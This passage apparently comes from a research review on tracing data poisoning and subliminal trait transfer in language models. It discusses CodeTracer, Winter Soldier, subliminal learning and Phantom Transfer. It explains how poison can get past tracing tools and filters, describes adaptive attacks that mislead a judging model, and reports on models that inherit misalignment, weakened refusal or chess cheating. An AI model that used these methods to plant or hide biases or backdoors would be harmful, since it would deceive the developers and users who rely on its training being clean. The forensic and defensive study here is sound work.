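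The developers tested ten attacks, two of them adaptive, on three vulnerabilities. The first was an unsafe way of filling in web-page templates, which can let an outsider run code on the server. The second was the missing certificate check, and the third was a network service that accepts connections from anywhere. For most attacks, they mixed 20 poisoned examples into 80,000 clean files. One attack makes seven variants of each example, so they used 140 for it. For each test, they collected 100 unsafe suggestions from the poisoned model to stand in for users' reports.

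The table shows the range of results across the eight non-adaptive attacks. The false negative rate is the share of poisoned files that a method missed.

| | Templates | Certificate checks | Open network service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate before tracing | 17–72% | 23–89% | 23–85% |
| False negative rate, CodeTracer | 0–3% | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| False negative rate, Chicago method | 17–68% | 65–86% | 68–89% |
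| Clean files CodeTracer flagged, out of 80,000 | 26–52 | 25–72 | 28–69 |
| Attack success rate after removing the files CodeTracer flagged | 0–2% | 0–3% | 0–2% |

CodeTracer's false positive rate, the share of clean files that it wrongly flagged, was between 0.03% and 0.09%. Clean files usually outnumbered poisoned ones 4,000 to one, so even these low rates substantially reduced its precision, the share of flagged files that were poisoned. In the simplest attack on templates, the tool found nearly all of the 20 poisoned files but also flagged 40 clean ones, so its precision was about a third. In the other tests with 20 poisoned files, precision ranged from 22% to 44%.

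The harmless files on the list matter more to an investigator than to a developer. A developer who wants to remove the backdoor can delete 40 harmless files out of 80,000 with little effect. For an investigator who wants to know whom to question, most of the files on the list would be false leads. The list is still useful because someone could read 60 files in an afternoon, but nobody should treat a file's presence on it as an accusation against its author.

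The developers also ran the tool on 8 million clean files with the same number of poisoned ones. It again missed no more than 2% of the poisoned files, with a reported false positive rate of 0.00. Among 8 million files, a rate that rounds to zero could still mean thousands of false positives, although a shortlist of 500 would cap the number in any one trace.

None of the sixteen baselines came close to these results overall. Ten were tracing methods, four were defences that look for poison without starting from a known bad output, and two were tools for diagnosing ordinary software failures. The comparison somewhat favours CodeTracer, because several of the tracing methods were designed for other jobs, such as finding which document in a prompt supports an answer. The Chicago method's poor result is more informative. CodeTracer's developers attribute it to the poisoned code being too similar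 to clean code to form a separate cluster. The group of poisoned samples was also tiny compared with those in the Chicago team's own tests.

The two adaptive attacks assumed an attacker who knew CodeTracer's full design. One padded the malicious functions with unrelated code to lower their similarity scores, and the tool missed 5% of the poisoned files. The other added comments meant to mislead the language model that makes the final judgement, and the tool missed 2%. According to the developers, padding fails because the malicious function remains a separate unit and usually still scores higher than clean code. The comments fail because the judging model works from a fingerprint produced without using the attacker's file.

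These are good results, though the developers report them only for the template vulnerability. Both attacks left the unsafe code in the file and were designed to keep the tool from detecting it, so the results provide little evidence about an attacker who can leave that code out entirely.

### Does the guilty file have to contain the fault?

CodeTracer assumes that the files behind an unsafe suggestion contain the same unsafe logic, but the resemblance can be quite loose. In one attack, random text replaced part of the unsafe code in every poisoned copy, and the tool still missed no more than 3%. In another test, the developers divided the unsafe logic among several functions, each harmless alone, and the tool missed 2%. In every test, however, the files contained recognisable pieces of the unsafe logic.

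Other tools that trace by resemblance are more literal. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a system that compares a language model's answer with the model's entire training collection, trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), and displays the passages that match word for word, in 4.5 seconds on average. Exact matching fails on computer code once someone renames the variables. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can also find renamed copies, by searching for similar code and then comparing the best candidates more closely.

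Gurioli and colleagues note that their tool finds candidate sources but does not establish that the model memorised any of them. They exclude code that does the same job in a different way, because a model may have generalised from many files, leaving no single source to find. CodeTracer includes such code and does not need a single source, because it lists every file that seems to contain the fault. However, being listed shows what a file contains, not how it affected the model.

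The last row of the table is a partial answer to this objection. Attack success fell to 3% or less after the developers removed the flagged files, so the list must have included the cause, though some files on it may not have contributed.

The developers considered only suggestions caused by a backdoor. This is a serious gap for anyone trying to tell sabotage from accident, because all three vulnerabilities are mistakes that honest programmers make. A model fine-tuned on ordinary public code could learn to skip certificate checks from programmers who left them out in a hurry. CodeTracer would probably list those programmers' files, since they would match the fingerprint as well as poisoned files do, and removing them would probably also stop the model from making the unsafe suggestions. Some of the clean files that CodeTracer flagged in the tests may have contained such honest mistakes.

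RAGForensics, a forerunner of CodeTracer, does include a check for errors that no attack caused. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the tool for systems in which a language model looks up texts in a database before it answers. RAGForensics removes the texts it identifies as responsible for a wrong answer and runs the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, the researchers conclude that it did not come from an attack. The check is easy in this setting because changing the database requires no retraining. It can show that the database was not the cause when the model itself had learned something false, but it cannot distinguish an accidental mistake in the database from a planted one, because removing either would change the answer.

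Both tools also rely on honest reports. CodeTracer's developers acknowledge the risk of a false flag and, like the Chicago team, recommend a human check. The risk seems greater with CodeTracer because it never queries the model. A malicious user could submit an unsafe line that resembles a rival's code so that the search leads to the rival's files. Asking the model to reproduce the suggestion before starting a trace would be an easy precaution.

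In these tests, CodeTracer found the responsible data, but it cannot identify who supplied that data without a provenance record. The files themselves may help show intent. Several of the attacks disguised the name of a software library so that security scanners would not recognise it, which an honest programmer has little reason to do. A saboteur who wants to pass for a careless colleague would write the mistake without the disguise. CodeTracer could find such a file as easily as any other, but its author could claim the mistake was accidental.

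### A secret that was never in the training data

A language model can also produce a text that a search of its training data will not find. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected passages that a model could complete word for word, deleted them from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages, mostly because the data still held near-copies or shorter fragments of them, or because they followed a pattern the model could continue, such as counting. When a stricter filter also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%, so a search for partial matches would have found most of the sources. But Liu and colleagues also built training sets that taught a model to complete a chosen text while sharing no long run of words with it.

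In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught language models to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data. They call this method indirect data poisoning. They poisoned less than 0.005% of the training tokens.

The method works because texts that look nothing alike can have similar gradients. Bouaziz and colleagues worked out the direction in which training on the secret would push a model, then searched for other texts whose combined push came as close to that direction as possible. A model trained on those texts changes roughly as if it had been trained on the secret, so it learns the secret.

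This method is meant to protect the owners of datasets. A publisher who suspects that a company has trained a model on its texts without permission usually cannot inspect the company's training data. The publisher can instead hide the poison in the dataset before releasing it and later give the suspected model the secret prompt. Planting the secret directly would teach it more reliably, but the company could then block its model from repeating anything found in the training data. A secret that is not in the data would get past such a filter.

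The publisher also needs to show that the model did not give the secret response by luck. Both the prompt and the response are random strings of tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 49,136. At each position in the response, the publisher looks at the 20 tokens that the model considers most likely and checks whether the secret token is among them. A model that never saw the poison has no information about the secret, so:

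chance of a hit at one position = 20 ÷ 49,136 ≈ 0.0004

The number of hits then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in tosses of a very lopsided coin. For a response of five tokens, the chance of three or more hits is about 7 in 10 billion. The p-value is the chance that an unpoisoned model would score at least as many hits as the suspected model. With four secrets of five tokens each and a model of 1.4 billion parameters, Bouaziz and colleagues obtained a p-value of 1.09 × 10⁻⁵⁵. The best other method they compared reached 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ and needed much more information from the model.

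Chance therefore cannot explain the result, provided that the publisher drew the secret at random beforehand. Someone could fake the result by looking at the model's answers and then declaring one of them to be the secret. A court would presumably want proof that the secret existed before the model did, such as a sealed copy with a reliable date.

The p-value also doesn't show how the poisoned texts reached the company or whether anyone there acted knowingly. A positive test is near-certain evidence only that the model trained on those texts. When the researchers moved the texts into a different dataset, models trained on that dataset learned the secret just as well. The company might therefore have taken the texts, without knowing their origin, from a third party that had copied them from the publisher.

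The poison had no clear effect on the models' scores on standard benchmarks, and training on a further billion clean tokens did not remove the secret. The poison worked better on larger models. In one test, 20% of response tokens were among the top 20 predictions of a model with 135 million parameters, compared with 80% for a model with 360 million and 100% for the largest.

### What remains of a search by resemblance

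CodeTracer would have trouble with this kind of poison. If no file contains the unsafe logic, the 500 files on the shortlist are just the most similar clean files, and the judging model should reject them all. The outcome could be worse if some honest files contained the same mistake. The search would then return those files as plausible causes, and the investigator might close the case as an accident. An attacker would not need to plant false evidence to get this result, because careless programmers would already have written those files.

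So far this is only a possibility, and *Winter Soldier* provides weaker support for it than its summary suggests. The paper describes the secret as sharing no run of tokens with the poison, but the poisoned sample it prints appears to repeat short fragments from the end of the secret sequence many times, though not the whole response. An investigator who had seen the secret response and searched for pieces of it might well have found the poison. The sample is also gibberish. Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to disguise it, and an off-the-shelf text-quality filter rated every poisoned sample as low quality. A developer who cleaned the data in the usual way might have removed the poison before training.

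The two studies are also hard to compare. CodeTracer's developers fine-tuned existing code models and asked which files had caused a realistic programming mistake, whereas Bouaziz and colleagues trained small general models from scratch and asked whether a dataset had been used in training. Bouaziz and colleagues knew the secret in advance, but an investigator starts with a suspicious output and doesn't know what the attacker intended. The secret was a random string, which has no unsafe logic for a fingerprint to describe, and CodeTracer's developers did not test an attack of this kind. *Winter Soldier* did not test whether the same method can teach a coherent habit, such as leaving out certificate checks wherever they are needed, but it does warn that malicious actors could use indirect poisoning to plant biases or vulnerabilities.

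*Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) uses "indirect" in a milder sense. The training data did not include the task that the attacker wanted to influence, but it did include the promoted content, so a similarity search could still have found that content.

Even without an attacker, the training data that resemble an output are often not the data that most influenced it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) compared passages that state a fact with passages that a gradient-based method identified as influential. A little extra training on the influential passages raised the model's confidence in the fact much more than extra training on the passages that state it. The two kinds of passage overlapped more in larger and better-trained models, so searching by resemblance may work somewhat better for those models, but many influential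 passages still did not state the fact.

Visible features of training examples are also a poor guide to which ones cause broad misbehaviour. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) examined models that became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, and used influence scores to identify which examples made the problem worse. An example's wrongness and assertiveness correlated somewhat with its score, but filtering the data by those features worked less well than filtering by influence. The researchers found no convincing explanation of what the most harmful examples had in common, and the top examples differed from model to model. An investigator could therefore use such scores to find the responsible data and still be unable to explain why those examples caused the misbehaviour.

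Searching for training data by its effect on the model might work better than searching by resemblance against *Winter Soldier*'s poison, which has to imitate the secret's gradient to work. UTrace looks for this kind of similarity, but it might still miss the poison, because the poisoned texts only have to match the gradient in combination and each one could match it weakly. Subliminal learning is also a problem for searches by resemblance, because the data give no visible hint of the trait. It doesn't require specially constructed gibberish.

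## Traits passed on through unrelated training data

The poison in *Winter Soldier* was gibberish that an ordinary quality filter could have caught. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a language model can also pick up another model's trait from tidy lists of numbers, which contain nothing for such a filter to detect.

### Owls in lists of numbers

In the experiment, the teacher and the student were copies of the same base model, the trained model from which fine-tuning starts. The researchers gave the teacher a trait, such as a love of owls, either by fine-tuning it or through a system prompt, an instruction that a model receives before every conversation. They then asked the teacher to continue short lists of numbers and filtered out every reply that contained anything but numbers in the requested format. They fine-tuned the student, a fresh copy of the base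 model, on the remaining replies. The student never received the instruction about owls, and none of its training examples mentioned them.

The researchers asked the student for its favourite animal in many different wordings, and it chose owls far more often than the base model did. As a control, they trained other students on numbers from a copy of the base model without the owl instruction, to check whether training on numbers was itself the cause. The result held for several animals and trees. In a later experiment with a different model, reported in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) found that students of a cat-loving teacher named a cat as an animal they loved in 42% of their answers, compared with 8% for the original model.

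Misalignment passed on in the same way. Students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave more unethical and dangerous answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. In another test, a student was trained on a teacher's chains of thought, the reasoning it wrote out before answering maths problems. The teacher had become misaligned through training on insecure code. The researchers kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and showed no sign of misalignment, but the student still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. This test is closer to real practice, because developers often train models on other models' reasoning.

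Cloud and colleagues also searched the data for visible traces of the traits. They read many examples, asked language models to classify the data, and gave models labelled examples to learn from. None of these methods detected the traits reliably. In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Alex Cloud says that even the model that wrote the numbers could not identify which trait they came from better than chance. The same article quotes Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, who suspects that the filter missed some meaningful references to the traits.

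Changing the base model provided the best evidence against this suspicion. Numbers from a teacher built on GPT-4.1 nano passed the trait to a student built on the same model, but not to one built on Qwen2.5. If the numbers had contained a readable hint about owls, the Qwen student should have been able to use it too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, and the researchers think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved state of an earlier model.

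### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out its core in a few lines. Let both models start from the same parameters, and let Δ be the change that training then made to the teacher's parameters. The student trains to match the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs, which need have nothing to do with the trait. If Δ is small, the gap between the two models' outputs is approximately

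JΔ

where J is a table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly. One small step of training to close this gap moves the student's parameters in the direction

JᵀJΔ

Multiplying this step by Δ gives a measure of how far it goes in the teacher's direction:

Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher. It moves the student toward the teacher unless the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs that the student copies.

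In a hypothetical model with two parameters, the trait depends only on the second. Training raises the teacher's first parameter by 1 and its second by 2. The student is trained only on an output equal to the sum of the two, so the gap it has to close is 3. The quickest way to close that gap is to raise both parameters equally. This raises the student's second parameter and the trait begins to appear, although the student was never trained on an output that measured it. Real networks have billions of parameters, but they also use the same parameters for many purposes.

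The theorem applies only when both models start from the same parameters and the changes are small enough for the approximation to hold. If the models start from different parameters, the gap between their outputs also reflects every other difference between them, and the same table J no longer describes both, so the square disappears from the formula. The guarantee also covers only the student's first step, whereas real training takes thousands, and it doesn't establish how much of the trait will pass.

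*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines what happens over many training steps in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to read digits, and the student learned only to copy the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student then read an average of 55% of real digits correctly over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

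At each step, the researchers compared the gradient for copying the spare outputs with the gradient for reading digits. The two pointed slightly in the same direction in 78% of steps, but the average cosine of the angle between them was 0.0075, so they were almost at right angles. When the researchers removed this small shared part at every step, the student copied the spare outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) extended the mathematics to many steps for the same kind of network. They predicted that adding spare outputs would increase the transfer and that random noise would work better than real images, and their experiments confirmed both.

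This small overlap is a problem for tools like UTrace that trace data by comparing gradients. If subliminal data in language models behave like those in the digit network, the examples responsible for the trait would score barely above zero, and the trait would come from thousands of examples that each shift the model slightly in the same direction.

How much of a trait passes to the student also depends on which outputs the student copies. Zhang and Chen poisoned a teacher by swapping the labels for trousers and sandals in a clothing task, then trained a student only on the teacher's outputs for handwritten digits. Almost none of the swap passed to the student in standard convolutional image networks. About 41% passed in a small, simple network, and about 95% in the simulated quantum networks that are the paper's main subject. The theorem is consistent with all of these results because it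 rules out only a first step in the wrong direction.

### Whether cheap fine-tuning is to blame

Many developers save memory by fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α ÷ r) × BA

B and A are two thin matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how many independent directions it can take. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students at different ranks on 10,000 number sequences. The effect was weak at very low ranks, peaked at intermediate ranks and then weakened. Students picked up a preference for cats most strongly at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. The researchers concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA.

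*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, November 2026) corrected this finding. The earlier study had used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the peak disappeared, and students trained at the lowest ranks picked up the trait most strongly. After training on about 26,000 sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 different sequences, however, the trait passed strongly at every rank they tested and under full fine-tuning.

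Repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect as using a larger one. After 40 passes over 10,000 sequences, the higher-rank students still showed less of the trait than students that had seen 26,000 different sequences twice. Feng and colleagues suggest that adopting the teacher's preference is the simplest way to fit the numbers when a student has limited freedom or too many examples to memorise. Penalties that keep a model close to its original weights also increased the transfer, so a developer who adds them as a precaution could strengthen the trait instead.

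LoRA therefore makes subliminal learning easier but is not necessary for it. However, the amount of data needed does constrain an attacker. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually take tens of thousands of separately generated examples, far more than some backdoors need.

Nief and colleagues also found that the trait can depend on the system prompt. In one test, a student model named the wolf in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without one. The base model named it in about 9%. An investigator who tests a model without the system prompt from its training could easily miss an inherited trait.

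### A direction inside the model

A language model represents the text it processes internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list, called a steering vector, to these activations can push the model towards a topic or attitude. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that an instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher generates.

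They measured the teacher's vector as the average difference between its activations with the instruction and without it. As the student trained, its activations moved steadily in that direction, but they hardly did so when the numbers came from a neutral teacher. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all the transfer. Undoing the student's movement along its learned vector removed more than half the trait. The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Four of the 16 animals had vectors that could not make the model name them as its favourite, and no student acquired a preference for any of those four.

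This explains why the base model matters, since different models represent the same concept with different directions. Blank and colleagues also concluded that the effect needs low-rank training and a particular class of training algorithm, but Feng and colleagues produced it without either one by using more data. The central claim about steering vectors doesn't depend on those two requirements.

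Steering vectors do not always fully reproduce the transfer of skills. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and trained a student on its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27% to 60%, while the best steering vector they could find reached only 49%. In a harder test, the teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random network. A student trained on the teacher's unrelated text explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, and a steering vector did about as well. On inputs outside the training range, the student still explained 29%, but the steering vector explained only 11%.

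In the harder test, transfer worked only when the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens. Training on the teacher's chosen tokens alone taught the student only the format of the answers. Someone who supplies only a text file would therefore find it harder to pass on a complicated skill.

Dubiński and colleagues also passed on a backdoor. Their teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences, with access to the token probabilities, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none of the prompts with men's names or no name. In another version, with 4.5 million sequences, the student picked up the backdoor from the chosen tokens alone. An arbitrary trigger is still strong evidence that somebody planted a backdoor, but they may have planted it in the teacher, and the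 student's developer might not have known about it.

### Hidden preferences in data that already exist

Aden-Ali and colleagues proposed a broader explanation in 2026, based on log-linearity. From existing datasets of paired answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better, they selected the pairs whose better answer became more likely relative to the other answer when a model was instructed to love owls. Training on one of these pairs moves a model only slightly towards loving owls. But because the logarithms of a model's probabilities combine in a roughly linear way, training on many of them has much the same effect as the instruction.

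This doesn't require generating any text, and the trait can pass to a different base model. Reading the pairs may not reveal the trait, but an automated search sometimes can. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents a method that searches for an instruction that would account for the data. The method recovered instructions that reflected the hidden trait.

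Most of these accounts are compatible. The theorem explains why a student with the same starting point drifts towards its teacher, and the steering vector describes that drift when the trait is a simple preference. Log-linearity explains how selected data can have a similar effect without a shared starting point. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) adds that a teacher turns its bias into numbers in an essentially random way, which only a model with the same internal structure can reverse. However, later evidence conflicts with the claim that LoRA is necessary and with the claim about training algorithms.

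Madl's *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) also argues that the explanations are compatible, because a trait can travel by different routes in different set-ups. Madl removed a company's name from everything the student learned to predict, but the student's probability of producing such a name still rose to 40% on average, about 2,500 times its original level. The preference travelled through related words, whose positions in the model's output vocabulary are close to the name's. This route does not need a shared starting point. In the purchasing assistant's case, deleting the storage company's name from distilled data might therefore not remove the preference for it.

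### How much of a trait gets through

Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured the share of a teacher's fault that reaches the student. They weakened two teachers' refusal of harmful requests by steering them, and trained students on the teachers' answers to harmless questions. The share passed on is

(student's rate − control student's rate) ÷ (weakened teacher's rate − normal teacher's rate)

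The table shows their results at the strongest setting, along with two results from Dubiński and colleagues that allow the same calculation. In the chess test, the teacher tried to cheat in every game, and the student trained only on the teacher's number sequences.

| Trait | Without the trait | Student | Teacher | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests, Qwen2.5 | 6% | 60% | 92% | 61% |
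| Answering harmful requests, Llama-2 | 2% | 33% | 97% | 32% |
| Counting letters correctly | 27% | 60% | 95% | 48% |
| Trying to cheat at chess | 11% | 58% | 100% | 53% |

The two models in the refusal test behaved differently at milder settings. When the Llama-2 teacher answered 45% of harmful requests, its student answered only 5%, and the student's rate rose sharply once the teacher's passed 90%. The Qwen2.5 student worsened gradually along with its teacher. Whether a mild fault survives distillation can therefore depend on the model.

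The refusal results are based on 100 test prompts and a single AI judge, and the researchers did not check whether steering the teachers in a random direction would have had a similar effect. The training data were also ordinary prose, which could contain visible hints of a more compliant attitude, a problem that is much less likely with lists of numbers.

A trait can also change as it passes from teacher to student. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher instructed to hate cats. These students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of their answers, nearly as often as the students of the cat-loving teacher, so they had picked up the topic but not the attitude. This did not happen with every trait. Students of a teacher that loved the colour crimson named it as their favourite in 65% of answers, compared with 3% when the teacher hated it. An assistant that recommends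 one storage company too often might even have inherited the habit from a teacher instructed to criticise that company.

### Retraining a different base model

These results mean that when every example contributes a little to a trait, an investigator may be able to trace it only to a batch of data, not to particular examples. In the purchasing case, she could read a file of number sequences line by line and find nothing about storage. She could still remove the whole file, retrain the model, and see whether the preference disappears.

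The model's weights may also reveal more than the data. Amjith and colleagues compared the changes LoRA made to a student's weights with the directions that represent individual words. Out of 12,688 English words, the word for the hidden trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. The method needs no training data, but these traits were single concepts, such as an animal or a colour, and subtler habits may be harder to find. In Madl's study, a tendency to agree with users' false statements passed to the student at about 63% of its strength in the teacher, and none of the study's four audits caught it.

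The investigator can repeat the fine-tuning with a different base model to find out how the data affected the original one. The table shows how she might interpret the results.

| Original base, same data | Different base, same data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trait appears | No trait | The data contain a pattern specific to the original base, so they probably came from a teacher with the same base |
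| Trait appears | Trait appears | The data contain readable hints, or the trait used a route that needs no shared base |
| No trait | No trait | Other data were responsible, or the retraining did not match the original training |

The first result would also narrow down the source by suggesting which model family the teacher belonged to. Traits passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which suggests that the test detects common ancestry even when models have different names. The result would not identify a person, since anyone can download a popular open-weight model and use it as a teacher.

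The test is easy to get wrong. The investigator has to reproduce the original rank, learning rate, amount of data and system prompt, because Feng and colleagues and Nief and colleagues showed that each of these can make the trait appear or vanish. The investigator also needs to know that the second base model can acquire such a trait. Blank and colleagues found the effect much weaker in a Gemma model than in a Qwen one, so a negative result with Gemma could mean only that Gemma doesn't pick up such traits easily. A sensible control would be to train the second base model on data from a teacher built from that same model and check that the trait passes.

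A positive result with the second base is also ambiguous, because Feng and colleagues observed weak transfer between different base models even with number sequences, and the Phantom Transfer attack works between model families. The researchers in all these studies also knew the teacher's trait in advance, so nobody has yet shown that the test works on a model with an unknown history.

### Inheritance without an attacker

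Even if the investigator establishes that the purchasing assistant inherited its preference from a teacher with the same base model, she still has no evidence of sabotage. Cloud and colleagues warn that companies could inadvertently pass on unwanted traits whenever they train on model-generated data. Distillation is routine, and DeepSeek, for example, has publicly released distilled versions of its R1 model. A developer could choose a capable teacher, filter its outputs carefully and still pass on a quirk that nobody had noticed.

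A saboteur could produce the same file on purpose, by giving a teacher model the preference and then offering its harmless-looking outputs to a developer who uses the same base model. The saboteur would have to guess the base model, supply a great deal of data and hope that the developer's training settings favour the transfer. Nief and colleagues call it an unstable channel. An attacker might still accept the risk of failure to have an innocent explanation, but would probably choose another method if reliability mattered more.

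The evidence of intent would have to come from the teacher's history. A useful provenance record would include the model and version that generated the data, along with any instructions and fine-tuning it had received. If the record showed that a contractor had told the teacher to love the storage company before asking it for lists of numbers, that would suggest the contractor planted the preference deliberately. If the teacher had no such instruction and already favoured the company when the contractor downloaded it, the contractor may be blameless. The investigator would then have to find out how the teacher acquired the preference, which may have come from another model through distillation by the teacher's developer.

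## Phantom Transfer: poison that survived filtering and paraphrasing

An attacker who relies on lists of numbers has to guess which base model the developer will train. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) largely removed the need to guess by using ordinary text instead. Their poisoned data appear only to teach a model to give short answers, but models from several developers came to favour a chosen person, country or religion after training on the data.

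### A lesson in short answers

The researchers imagined a company that wants its assistant to be more concise. A teacher model wrote brief answers to everyday instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of about 52,000 tasks, while favouring a chosen target. The researchers then removed every answer that visibly referred to the target. The remaining answers look harmless. One describes an API (a way for programs to communicate) as "a software intermediary".

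The four main targets, which the researchers say they picked arbitrarily, were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom. After training, each student answered 50 differently worded questions about its favourite religion, president, leader or country. The table shows the share of answers that named the target when Gemma-3, an open model from Google, was the teacher.

| Target | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemma-3 | OLMo-2 |
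|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 80% | 66% | 62% | 42% |
| Reagan | 84% | 76% | 92% | 74% |
| Stalin | 16% | 65% | 18% | 2% |
| United Kingdom | 44% | 46% | 34% | 10% |

As a control, the researchers trained the same students on short answers from a teacher that had not been told to favour anything. Those students named the target at most 2% of the time. A second set of poisoned data, written by GPT-4.1, also worked for every target except Stalin. The researchers suspect that GPT-4.1 refused to play an admirer of Stalin.

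Three more students, from the Gemma-4, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 families, picked up the preferences, but unevenly. Qwen3 named Reagan in 96% of its answers and Catholicism in 12%, while Gemma-4 named Reagan in 6% and Catholicism in 38%.

Training on the poisoned data would have given a developer the short answers it wanted. GPT-4.1's average answer fell from 273 characters to 33, almost the same as after clean training. One possible warning sign was GPT-4.1 Mini's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, which was 56% after training on Gemma-3's clean answers but only 23% to 36% after training on the poisoned ones. A developer with no clean version for comparison could easily blame the terse style for the low score.

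The attack does not work reliably for every target. In a separate test with 30 public figures, the largest student's tendency to name the chosen person rose by more than 30 percentage points for six of them, including Marie Curie and Neil Armstrong. For 20 of the others it changed by ten points or less, and for Pablo Picasso it did not change at all. Models tended to shift more towards people they already favoured, though this pattern was weak in the largest student. The method might therefore do nothing for someone who wanted a purchasing assistant to favour a little-known storage company.

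### Filters that knew what to look for

Draganov and colleagues first checked that their filters could catch other attacks. One filter looks for words that are unusually common compared with a reference dataset. Another uses a language model to work out what might be wrong with the data and then judge each example. Both caught every poisoned example in a conventional backdoor dataset that used a made-up word as its trigger.

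The researchers also built unrealistically strong "oracle" versions. The oracle word filter could compare the dataset with a clean copy, and the oracle judge received a description of the attack and its target. An oracle judge could find hidden messages when they used a code that could be described to it. In one test, the names of flowers stood for the answers to multiple-choice questions, and a judge that knew the code removed all 1,035 coded examples and none of the 1,035 harmless ones.

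No filter in the main comparison caught more than 6% of Phantom Transfer's poisoned examples. The basic judge flagged at most 1.2% of them, compared with 7.8% of a clean dataset, so the few it caught were probably little more than noise.

These recall figures depend partly on how the examples are labelled. Every answer from the biased teacher counts as poisoned, including answers such as "9.8 N" to a physics question, which may carry no bias. It matters more whether the preference survives after the suspicious examples are removed. The table compares each defence with randomly removing a tenth of the data. The last column averages 16 training runs across all four students and all four targets.

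| Defence | GPT-4.1 names Catholicism | GPT-4.1 Mini names Reagan | GPT-4.1 Mini names the UK | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 64% | 78% | 36% | 56% |
| Basic word filter | 74% | 84% | 36% | 52% |
| Oracle word filter | 80% | 84% | 34% | 53% |
| Basic judge | 74% | 62% | 34% | 53% |
| Oracle judge | 66% | 68% | 32% | 48% |
| Paraphrasing | 44% | 24% | 52% | 36% |

With only 50 questions per score, chance alone could move a single score by about ten points. The averages are more reliable, and all are far above the clean students' average of 0.25%.

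The oracle judge found some real hints. It flagged an answer in the British dataset that gave tea and rain as examples of a liquid, and the password "Vostok77" in the Stalin dataset. Removing such answers made little difference, so they cannot have been the main source of the preference.

Paraphrasing, in which another model rewrote every answer, worked best. It removed some telling phrases, such as the word "love" used to address the reader in a message of sympathy. But a paraphrase normally keeps the content of an answer, so an answer that mentions tea will still mention tea. This may be why paraphrasing weakened the attack but didn't stop it.

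The researchers also trained a classifier on examples of the poison itself, which no real defender would have. It sorted answers into five groups, one clean and four poisoned, with 30% to 40% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Removing every answer it labelled as poisoned completely stopped the attack on GPT-4.1 Mini for Stalin, the target it recognised best, but attacks for the other three targets still had success rates of 34% to 56%. Four older methods, which search for unusual examples in a numerical representation of the text, stopped none of the attacks.

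None of these tests involved human reviewers. The examples looked harmless to the researchers, but an attentive reader with time to study the dataset might notice a pattern that the filters missed.

### Nobody knows what carries the preference

The preference passes between model families, so its transfer cannot depend entirely on the shared starting point that the mathematical account of subliminal learning requires. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations from similar pretraining text. If admirers of Britain tend to write in a certain style, a model might associate that style with Britain even when the text doesn't mention the country. This would also help explain why answers to open-ended instructions carried more of the preference, since such instructions give the teacher more freedom in what to write.

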